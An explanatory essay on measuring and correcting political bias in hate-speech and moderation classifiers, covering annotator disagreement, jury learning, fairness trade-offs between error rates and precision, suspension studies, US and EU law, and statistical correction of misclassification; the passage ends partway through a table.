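Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, report that a model's error rate was mostly similar across groups of annotators. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b three kinds of prompt and compared its labels with those of individual annotators on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, using about 1,000 annotations from each dataset. No difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The paper's text gives 21 tests and its table lists 24, but the smallest p-value was 0.031, which would not pass the correction with either number.

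However, none of the tests compared political groups. The irony and sarcasm tests grouped annotators by gender, age and ethnicity, and the irony test also grouped them by nationality. The hate speech test, which used tweets about Brexit, compared three Muslim immigrants in the UK with three other people.

The sarcasm data came closest to an exception. With one prompt, the model disagreed with Black annotators 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant. The samples were also too small to rule out modest gaps. With two equal groups of 500 annotations and an error rate of 30%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about eight points. It would usually miss a gap as small as the one Pofcher and colleagues found between the parties.

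People can disagree strongly about labels without affecting a model's overall error rate. In the Brexit tweets, one group labelled 5% of its sample hateful and the other 21%, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were within four points of each other with every prompt. As with author groups, similar error rates could still hide opposite kinds of mistakes.

Mehrotra and colleagues found much larger differences in their main experiments. When GPT-5.2 rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, its estimates were off by 25 to 28 percentage points for annotators aged 50 and over, depending on the prompt, and by 8 to 14 points for those aged 18 to 34. Whether a model fits one group of annotators worse than another depends on the task and the group, so these results can't settle the question for political parties.

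### Majority vote and balanced panels

A majority vote favours whichever group is largest. When Weerasooriya and colleagues first recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. A random panel of three from this pool would have a Democratic majority 73% of the time and a Republican majority 13% of the time. Sap and colleagues note that the imbalance is sometimes deliberate, as the creators of several hate speech datasets chose annotators for their liberal views.

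A majority vote can also remove the most disputed posts from the test. Pofcher and colleagues dropped 11.3% of comments from their majority-labelled data because the three annotators each chose a different label. A classifier will probably look more accurate without such comments, and the accuracy gap between political groups could change if one group wrote more of them.

Mosleh and his co-authors used politically balanced groups to rate news sites, which prevents one party from outnumbering the other but doesn't guarantee equal influence. On a panel of one Democrat, one Republican and one independent, the independent often has the deciding vote. Independents agreed with Democrats more often than with Republicans about the LGBTQ+ comments, so the majority label probably matched the Democrats' label more often than the Republicans'. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and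 no independents avoids this problem, but will tie on posts that divide the parties.

Asking one party's members to guess what the other would say is a poor substitute for recruiting both. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked annotators to predict other groups' reactions. On the general comments, Democrats' and independents' predictions about Republicans agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.49), but less well with what Republicans actually said (0.37 for Democrats and 0.35 for independents). On abortion, the Democrats' predictions were no better than chance. Annotators who share a mistaken idea of another group can therefore produce consistent but wrong labels.

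Simulating the missing annotators with a language model isn't reliable either. Mehrotra and colleagues told eight models to answer as people of a given gender, age and education. For offensiveness, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average error in estimating the groups' ratings from 29 points with an ordinary prompt to 48. With ten labelled examples in the prompt, the error was 5 points. The experiment did not use political personas. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) instead proposes adjusting a model's output to match an individual annotator's ideology.

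### Separate scores for each group of annotators

An auditor can avoid choosing one set of labels by reporting accuracy for each combination of author group and annotator group, as in the invented example. Readers can then see whether the ranking of the author groups reverses when the annotator group changes.

Reporting accuracy on the posts that both panels labelled the same way also helps. In the example, the classifier is correct on 80 of 92 undisputed posts by left-leaning authors (87%) and 74 of 82 by right-leaning authors (90%). This three-point gap is the same whichever panel supplies the labels. But it leaves out the disputed posts, which make up 8% of posts by left-leaning authors and 18% of those by right-leaning authors, and may be the ones users care about most.

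*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, and its results show that a pooled score can hide failures for particular groups. Four models passed when compared with all annotators together, but only one passed separately for all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Two of the other three failed only for Latino annotators, and all the failures were narrow. The same method could compare political groups if the annotators' politics were known.

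Separate scores require enough annotators from each group to distinguish real disagreement from individual inconsistency. Even with separate scores, a platform that has to remove or keep a post can't follow both panels when they disagree.

### How jury learning reaches a verdict

Jury learning, in which the operator chooses whose views count, does produce a single decision. The dataset that Gordon and colleagues used contained 107,620 social media comments, with five people rating the toxicity of each one from 0 to 4. It recorded the political affiliation of its 17,280 annotators, along with their race, gender and other characteristics. The method works as follows:

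1. Train a model to predict how a particular annotator would rate a particular comment. Its inputs are the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to, much as a film recommendation system combines information about films and viewers.
2. Choose the makeup of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals.
3. Draw 12 annotators at random who fit that description, predict each one's rating of the new comment, and average the ratings.
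4. Repeat this with 100 juries and take the median of their averages, so that a few unusual juries have little effect.
5. Label the comment toxic if the median is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic".

The method can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the model predicts a rating of 1.5 from every liberal and 0.8 from every conservative. A jury of six liberals and six conservatives averages 1.15, so the comment counts as toxic. It still counts as toxic with four liberals and eight conservatives, who average 1.03, but not with three and nine, who average 0.98. Reversing the verdict therefore requires replacing three liberals on the 12-person jury with conservatives, which gives some idea of how much the verdict depends on the jury's politics.

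A conventional model that gave every annotator the same prediction was off by an average of 0.90 points on the five-point scale. A version of the jury model that knew only which groups annotators belonged to was off by 0.81, and the full version by 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals. Politics, race, gender and other recorded characteristics only roughly predicted how someone would rate a comment, so a jury with equal numbers from each party could still misrepresent both parties if its members were not typical of their party.

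When online moderators designed their own juries, the shares of liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly from those in the original dataset, though there were fewer independents. These juries mostly reclassified divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about the reclassified comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

The operator still has a lot of power over the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could leave out a relevant group, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup and letting outsiders try different juries. This would make a political slant easier to notice but wouldn't establish the right political balance.

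### Labels with a right answer

Some labels are right or wrong regardless of what partisans think. A post that gives the wrong date for an election is false even if everyone on one party's panel marks it true. Scoring a misinformation classifier against that panel would treat a mistake as a legitimate point of view. A jury with enough mistaken members would build the mistake into the classifier.

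The objection can also apply to judgements of prejudice. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, people who endorsed more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist. It would be odd to treat their labels as just another valid view of what is racist. Gordon and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they say that choosing racist jurors will produce a racist model.

Defenders of panels and juries can reply that somebody still has to identify the right answer, and even experts disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the links they assessed. Precise definitions don't always help either. Many creators of hate speech datasets gave annotators detailed definitions of toxicity, but Sap and colleagues point out that some of these datasets are still biased against African-American English.

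Some labels are better than others, even when the right one is hard to find. An annotator who mistakes a friendly expression in African-American English for an insult has misunderstood the post, and might change the label after learning what the expression means. Two annotators who understand a joke about abortion equally well may still disagree about whether it is offensive, and more information may not resolve their disagreement. It makes sense to correct misunderstandings before scoring a classifier, and to report disagreements between annotators who understand the post.

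The right annotators therefore depend on what the label is supposed to record. Election officials' records can confirm a date, people trained in a platform's rules can judge whether a post breaks them, and a politically balanced panel can show what users find offensive. These labels are not interchangeable. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked annotators whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the general comments they had marked as offensive, and independents wanted to remove 17%. If a platform removed everything that one party found offensive, it would take down far more than that party wanted.

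## When unequal errors are unfair

Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning users agree about which posts are hateful, but an audit finds that a platform's classifier makes different mistakes on each side's posts. To decide whether that is unfair, people have to agree on what equal treatment means. Equal treatment has several reasonable definitions, and a classifier usually can't satisfy all of them when one side posts more hateful material than the other.

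### Who each mistake harms

A false positive harms the author. The platform may remove a harmless post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Readers who would have liked the post may miss it.

A false negative leaves a hateful post up, which mostly harms its targets and other readers, while its author avoids a penalty for breaking the rules. So if a classifier misses more of the hateful posts by right-leaning authors, those authors are not the people it harms.

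Suppose each side writes 100 hateful posts, aiming 90 at the other side and 10 at its own. The classifier misses 20% of the posts by left-leaning authors and 50% of those by right-leaning authors. The missed posts then include 47 aimed at people on the left and 23 aimed at people on the right. A platform that compared only how it treats authors could overlook this difference.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

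Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several fairness criteria for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Three of them carry over directly to posts:

| Criterion | What must be equal for both sides | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | Share of all posts that the classifier flags | Statistical parity |
| Equal error rates | False positive rate and false negative rate | Error rate balance |
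| Equal precision | Share of flagged posts that are hateful | Predictive parity |

Equal error rates protect individual authors, because someone who writes a harmless post runs the same risk of a wrong flag whatever their politics. Equal precision matters more to a moderator reviewing flags, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct whichever side the author is on.

Equal flagging rates are harder to defend in content moderation. They would make sense if both sides broke the rules equally often, or if the labels were too unreliable to show whether they did. Chouldechova considers this criterion well suited to hiring and university admissions, where a law may call for equal proportions from each group, but difficult to justify for predicting crime. It is similarly difficult to justify for flagging hateful posts if one side writes more of them.

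### How the definitions conflict

Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each. In both groups, the classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The only difference is that 10% of group A's posts are hateful, compared with 5% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 100 | 50 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 47.5 |
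| All flags | 125 | 87.5 |
| Precision | 64% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.3% |

The counts include half posts because they are averages. Even though the error rates are equal, each group has a reason to complain. Group A gets over 40% more flags than group B, and more than half of the flags in group B are wrong.

Accuracy is slightly higher for group B because it has more harmless posts, which are easier for this classifier. Equal accuracy would be a poor goal here, because a developer who couldn't improve results for group A could achieve it only by adding seven or eight mistakes on group B's posts.

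The developer could instead aim for equal precision or equal flagging rates. This table leaves group A as it was and shows what each choice could mean for group B:

| Group B under | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | All flags | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 46% | 5.0% |
| Equal precision | 40 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 64% | 2.4% |
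| Equal flagging rates | 45 | 80 | 125 | 36% | 8.4% |

If the classifier has equal precision for both groups, harmless posts in group A are about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. If it flags both groups at the same rate, harmless posts in group B are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Equal flagging rates are also wasteful, because group B has only 50 hateful posts, so at least 75 of its 125 flags would be wrong.

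### Why a better design doesn't remove the conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate. The hateful posts that the classifier flags make up p × recall of all the group's posts, and the harmless posts that it flags make up (1 − p) × false positive rate. The ratio of harmless to hateful posts among the flags is (1 − precision) / precision. Putting these together gives the equation in Chouldechova's paper:

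false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same for both groups, each group's false positive rate is proportional to its ratio of harmful to harmless posts, p / (1 − p). This ratio is 10/90 for group A and 5/95 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.1 times as high. The exception is a classifier that never flags a harmless post, which has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero for both groups, and can also have equal recall.

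Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. The data supported both claims. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal recall would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

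The choice of criterion has practical consequences. Chouldechova proves that if everyone with a high-risk score gets the same extra penalty, the average penalty for people who did not reoffend differs between the two groups by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a platform suspended authors for seven days per flag, they would be suspended for an average of 0.35 days per harmless post in group A and, under equal precision, 0.17 days in group B.

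### The result for probability scores

Many classifiers give each post a probability before they apply a threshold, so a developer might hope to be fair at that stage. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a similar conflict exists there. They consider three conditions, which for hateful posts would be:

1. Scores mean what they appear to mean in each group. Of the posts with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are hateful. This is calibration.
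2. Harmless posts have the same average score in both groups.
3. Hateful posts have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier can predict perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of harmless posts and y the average score of hateful ones. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

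(1 − p)x + py = p

which can be rearranged, unless y is 1, as

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. When the base rates differ, x and y can match across groups only if every harmless post scores 0 and every hateful post scores 1, which satisfies the original equation for any base rate. For example, if hateful posts average 0.55 in both groups of the example above, harmless posts must average 0.05 in group A and about 0.024 in group B.

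The theorem assumes that every post has a correct label, which people with different politics may dispute. It makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to human moderators as well as software, and to classifiers whether or not they are given the author's group. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

They also show that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. A developer can come closer to satisfying them when two political groups behave much alike. If group B's base rate were 9% instead of 5%, equal error rates would give the group 61% precision, close to group A's 64%.

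However, even a modest difference in base rates can account for much of a measured gap. Fulay and Roy's classifier had false positive rates of 8.2% for left-leaning authors and 10.2% for right-leaning ones. Its precision and recall were within a point of 62.5% for both groups. If they had been exactly 62.5%, the equation would give false positive rates of 8.4% and 9.9%, because right-leaning authors had more negative posts in the sample. So about 1.4 points of the two-point gap would remain even with equal precision and recall. Someone who cares about equal precision would find almost nothing wrong with this classifier, but someone concerned about people who write harmless posts would still object to the full two-point gap.

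### What unequal suspensions show

A 2024 *Nature* study of Twitter suspensions by Mosleh, Rand and three colleagues measured outcomes, not errors. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared US election hashtags in October 2020, then drew a random sample of 9,000. Half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020 and half had shared #Trump2020, so the study grouped users by a public sign of support for a candidate.

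The researchers recorded which news sites each account had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the accounts that shared the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those that shared the Biden one, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

The researchers measured news quality using ratings of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was, as did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

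They also simulated politically neutral policies that suspended accounts for sharing low-quality news, and conservatives still had more suspensions. To see how this can happen, suppose every low-quality link carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever shares it. A user who shares five such links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, while one who shares 20 has an 18.2% chance, almost four times as high.

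Equal flagging rates are a bad test of bias when the groups behave differently. Rand cautions that the sampled users were not representative of Americans and that the results describe one period.

The study can't show whether Twitter made more mistakes about one side, because nobody checked which suspensions were correct. Twitter suspended 196 of every 1,000 accounts that had shared the Trump hashtag and 45 of every 1,000 that had shared the Biden one. Those suspensions could include ten mistakes on each side, or 50 on the Trump side and two on the Biden side, and the suspension rates would be the same. To find the error rates, reviewers would have to examine suspended and unsuspended accounts from both groups and decide which had broken the rules. The quality of the sites someone links to can't replace that review, because an unreliable site can publish a true article and Twitter also suspended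 accounts for other reasons.

The Community Notes study comes a little closer to measuring precision. Renault and colleagues report that 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts reached helpful status, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. After they controlled for topic and account features such as follower count, the odds of reaching helpful status were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts.

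But a classifier can have higher precision for one group and still be biased against it. In the base-rate example, suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 8% of group A's harmless posts instead of 5%. Precision for group A would fall from 64% to 53%, which is still above group B's 46%. An auditor who looked only at precision would think the classifier favored group A, even though it wrongly flagged a larger share of group A's harmless posts than of group B's.

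### When the best possible classifier has a gap

Even the best possible classifier usually performs differently for groups whose data differ, and the kind of gap depends on how they differ. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish several kinds of difference, three of which are easy to translate into political terms:

| How the sides differ | Invented example | Does knowing the author's side improve predictions? |
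|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One side writes more borderline jokes, but a given text is equally likely to be hateful whoever wrote it | No |
| Label shift | One side writes more hateful posts, but both sides' hateful posts look alike, and so do their harmless ones | Yes |
| Outcome shift | The same phrase is usually a joke on one side and an insult on the other | Yes |

The best possible predictions guarantee equal error rates only under label shift, and only if the classifier doesn't use the author's politics. Under covariate shift, the side with more borderline jokes will probably have lower accuracy, because nobody could classify those jokes reliably from the text. The developer could equalize accuracy by misclassifying more of the other side's posts, but that wouldn't help any user.

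The last column of the table creates a dilemma between accuracy and fairness. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless posts in both groups, and the base rates are again 10% for group A and 5% for group B. A post with this phrase has a 53% chance of being hateful if it comes from group A and a 34% chance if it comes from group B. A classifier that used the author's group and a 50% threshold would flag the post from group A but not an identical post from group B. This would make it more accurate, but it would also penalize people for the behaviour of others who share their politics, which Peters would call unfair even if the predictions were accurate.

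Pfohl and colleagues' experiments with US census data suggest that the value of information about group membership varies by task. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance, and did so for nearly every group. The improvements were smaller for predictions of who earned over $50,000. The experiments did not include political groups.

A test set can also create a gap that does not exist on the platform, especially if it contains only posts that users have reported. Suppose 10% of each side's posts are hateful, and a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both sides. Its precision is then 64% for each. Users report half of the hateful posts from each side, but they report 5% of the left's harmless posts and 50% of the right's, perhaps because more left-leaning users report posts they dislike. If reporting is otherwise unrelated to the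 classifier's mistakes, an auditor will measure 95% precision for the left and 64% for the right. Adding more reported posts would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias. The auditor would need to know how people choose what to report, or use a random sample of posts instead.

This defence of unequal performance mainly concerns ideal classifiers, but the gap in a real one may come from poor training. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that accurate prediction serves the goal of fairness and that the labels are sound. They describe the choice of goal as a moral question outside the scope of their analysis.

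### Whether politics should count like race or sex

Someone could accept these points about error rates and still think that political groups don't need special protection. One reason is that people choose their politics, an objection Peters tried to answer. Another is that a platform's rules may concern the content of political beliefs, whereas a person's race has no bearing on whether a post is false. A rule against denying election results will affect one party more if more of its supporters deny them, and enforcing the rule is not prejudice.

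The fact that people choose their politics doesn't settle the matter, because people also choose and change their religion, which anti-discrimination laws commonly protect. A better reason for caution is that political groups can organize to exploit a fairness rule. Suppose a platform promised to flag the same share of both parties' posts. A campaign could then get its supporters to post far more falsehoods, and the platform would have to ignore many of them or flag more harmless posts by the other party. Requiring equal false positive rates doesn't reward this tactic in the same way, because those rates only measure how often the platform flags posts that follow the rules.

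The best argument for protecting political groups is that voters in a democracy need to hear from both sides. A platform can affect what they hear without intending to. If each party's supporters wrote ten million harmless posts, and the false positive rates were 5% for one party and 2.4% for the other, a platform that removed every flagged post would take down 500,000 of the first party's harmless posts and about 240,000 of the second's. The first party's supporters would find it harder to reach people who might agree with them and to persuade voters to change any law that governed the platform.

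This argument supports protecting people's ability to say permitted things, whatever their party, but not removing the same number of posts from each party. For automatic removal, the false positive rate is therefore the most important figure to compare. A gap in that rate isn't conclusive proof of unfairness if one side writes more borderline posts, but a gap between similar posts would be hard to justify. Where a person reviews each flag before anything happens, a wrong flag does less harm to the writer, and precision matters more because it affects how carefully moderators need to check.

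Unequal errors can also be unfair to the people whom abusive posts target. Hateful posts can drive people out of a debate, so a platform that protects one party's supporters from abuse better than the other's fails to treat the two groups as political equals. Removing fewer posts by mistake may mean missing more abuse. Chouldechova's point that fairness is a social and ethical concept applies here, since no formula can determine how many wrong removals are justified to avoid missing one threat.

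### US law

The main federal civil rights laws don't prohibit a private website from discriminating against people because of their politics. The employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Some local laws go further, including one in Washington, D.C., that lists political affiliation. The First Amendment restricts the government and doesn't give users a right to post on a private platform.

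The law may even protect the platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts. But the majority said that choosing and arranging posts in a feed can be protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with it just to create a better ideological balance.

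MIT Sloan reports that Rand and other scholars responded to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into platforms that deny or degrade access because of users' speech or affiliations. Their findings are relevant because complaints about bias often rely on counts of suspensions. But an inquiry doesn't oblige platforms to measure error rates by party, and an accuracy gap alone would not normally give a user a claim under federal anti-discrimination law.

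### Accuracy reporting in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring separate accuracy figures, but for languages instead of political groups. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced with Article 42 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt. Article 42 also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break down these indicators by each official language of the member states.

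The law therefore already recognises that an overall score can hide poor performance for one group. But a classifier could be equally accurate in German and Polish while making far more mistakes about one party's supporters in each country. The Act itself also does not define accuracy, so a platform could report a figure that is high only because few posts break the rules.

Very large platforms must also assess how their services could harm freedom of expression, civic debate and elections. A platform could include an audit of classifier accuracy across political groups in that assessment, but no provision specifically requires one.

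Outsiders can't calculate the missing figures from what platforms publish. The first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports from eight large social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. It also compared the reports with a public database to which platforms submit a record of each moderation decision. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records do not identify the user or the post, so an auditor could not sort them by the author's politics or check whether the decisions were right.

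### European rules on using political data

To run its own audit, a platform would have to process data about its users' political opinions. EU law treats such data as sensitive, like data about health, religion and ethnic origin, and generally bars companies from processing it without a specific legal basis.

A change to the European Union's AI Act has created such a basis for bias testing. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring and policing, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this to companies that provide or use other AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation's stated reason is that detecting bias is a substantial public interest, and it mentions biased tools for assessing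 permit applications as an example.

A content moderation classifier would probably fall under the extended rule. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Freedom of expression is a fundamental right, so a large gap in false positive rates could plausibly qualify. The company must also meet all of these conditions:

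- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect them.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- Nobody outside the company receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
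- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

These conditions reduce the danger that a list of users' political opinions will leak or be used for another purpose, such as targeted advertising. But they make it harder for anyone else to check the audit. A platform could not use this provision to send politically labelled accounts to a university, and once it has deleted the labels, it can't rerun exactly the same test on a later classifier.

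In a joint opinion of January 2026, the data protection authorities had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text closely follows the recommendation on strict necessity. It also states that the extended rule creates no obligation to look for bias. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that many of the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Those rules would not normally cover a moderation classifier.

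The EU is considering a separate proposal to change its general data protection law. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, but the proposal is not yet law. For now, a European platform may test its classifier for a political accuracy gap under strict conditions, but it is not required to.

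## How to correct a gap in the classifier or in the analysis

If an audit finds that a classifier makes different mistakes on each side's posts, a researcher who only needs averages can correct the results instead of the classifier, but a platform that acts on individual posts has to change the classifier.

### A difference that does not exist

Suppose left-leaning users write 10,000 posts in total, right-leaning users write another 10,000, and 20% of each group's posts are hostile. A classifier finds 80% of each group's hostile posts, but it wrongly flags 5% of the left's harmless posts and 10% of the right's.

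| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Share of posts flagged | 20% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% |

Someone who counted flags would conclude that the right was a fifth more hostile than the left, even though overall accuracy is 90%, which many researchers would consider good enough. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 to 5.1 points, so it excludes the true difference of zero. Collecting more posts would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

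The left's figure is correct only because the 400 false flags happen to equal the 400 missed posts. Zephyr's errors cancelled in the same way in the study by Kotte, where 43% of the tweets were hateful and Zephyr missed 31.6% of those and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. At other base rates, these errors don't cancel. If 20% of one group's tweets and 60% of another's were hateful, Zephyr would flag 33% and 51% at the same error rates, so a 40-point difference would appear as 18 points.

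Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. A classifier overstates a group's rate by

false positive rate × (1 − base rate) − false negative rate × base rate

and the measured difference between two groups is wrong by the difference between their two results. Here the rule gives 0 points for the left and 4 for the right.

Crayton's data show how large the effect can be, although the groups were prompts given to language models and the reference labels came from another model. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.92 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. When Crayton used the reference labels instead, one difference shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3 points, and the remaining difference might have been due to chance.

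TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a similar problem with Perspective API, which was 92% accurate on their 448,000 news comments. The API wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when they used the API's labels, but this relationship disappeared when they used human labels. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used trained text classifiers, only one corrected for classification errors.

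Fulay and Roy's published figures allow a rough check by author group. The classifier's precision and recall imply that it marked about 18.1% of left-leaning authors' posts and 21.2% of right-leaning authors' posts as negative, compared with 18.4% and 20.8% in the human labels. Its errors therefore seem to have widened the difference between the groups by around 0.6 percentage points. The published figures are too rounded to confirm this, but the distortion was evidently small.

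### Recovering the true rate

The share of posts that a classifier flags is made up of correct and false flags:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and derived in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

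The corrected rate is (20 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 20%, for the left and (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), also 20%, for the right, so the false difference disappears.

The correction works only with separate error rates for each side. A researcher who used the overall false positive rate of 7.5% for both would get 17.2% for the left and 22.8% for the right. The false difference would grow from 4 points to 5.5.

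Mistakes in the error rates also carry through to the answer. If the researcher measured the right's false positive rate as 8% instead of 10%, the corrected rate would be 22.2% instead of 20%. Measuring recall as 78% instead of 80% would change it only to 20.6%. For small mistakes,

- an error of one point in the false positive rate moves the result by (1 − true rate) / (recall − false positive rate) points, here 1.1
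- an error of one point in recall moves it by true rate / (recall − false positive rate) points, here 0.3.

The false positive rate matters more because most posts are harmless. Both effects grow as recall and the false positive rate get closer, which is why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak classifiers. With 30% recall and a 20% false positive rate, a one-point error in the false positive rate would move the result by about eight points.

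With small samples, the correction can give impossible or very imprecise results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to film recommendations, where one of the error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Crayton had 48 labelled responses per prompt. Correcting a difference of 11.3 points gave 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide for the correction to be useful.

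The interval around the corrected rate therefore has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation: it draws a new sample of the texts and new values for the error rates, recalculates the corrected rate, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The study also had to assume that error rates measured on one kind of comparison applied to another. A researcher who measures error rates on politicians' posts and applies them to ordinary users' posts makes the same kind of assumption.

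### Could unequal errors explain a published finding?

*Ideological asymmetries in online hostility, intimidation, obscenity, and prejudice* (Badaan, Hoffarth and colleagues, 2023) compared the language of liberals and conservatives on Twitter. The researchers collected tweets from spring 2016 that mentioned groups such as immigrants, Christians or rich people. Trained students coded 7,000 of the tweets for six kinds of language. The researchers used the coded tweets to build a BERT classifier and ran it on 670,973 tweets. They estimated users' politics with Barberá's follow-network method, which gave them 325,717 tweets by users they could place on a scale from liberal to conservative.

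They found that conservatives used more threats, name-calling, stereotypes and negative prejudice (defined as dislike based on generalizations about a group). Conservatives also used slightly more hateful language, and liberals slightly more obscenities.

The main text gives one F-score per category, from 0.74 for obscenity down to 0.33 for stereotypes, and no scores by users' politics. Without scores by political group, readers can't correct the results, but they can work out how unequal the errors would have to be to produce the whole difference between political groups.

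The next table does this for two users, one a standard deviation more liberal than average and the other a standard deviation more conservative. The flagged shares are estimates from the study's regression results. The last two columns show the false positive rates that would produce those shares if both users wrote such tweets equally often. These rates also depend on two assumptions. The first is that the classifier flagged about the right number of tweets overall, which makes its recall equal to its F-score, and the second is that its recall was the same for both users.

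| Category | F-score | Flagged, liberal | Flagged, conservative | False positive rate needed, liberal | False positive rate needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prejudice | 0.49 | 8.7% | 19.0% | 2.6% | 14.4% |
| Name-calling | 0.55 | 5.6% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Threats | 0.42 | 2.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Stereotypes | 0.33 | 5.6% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Hatred | 0.70 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

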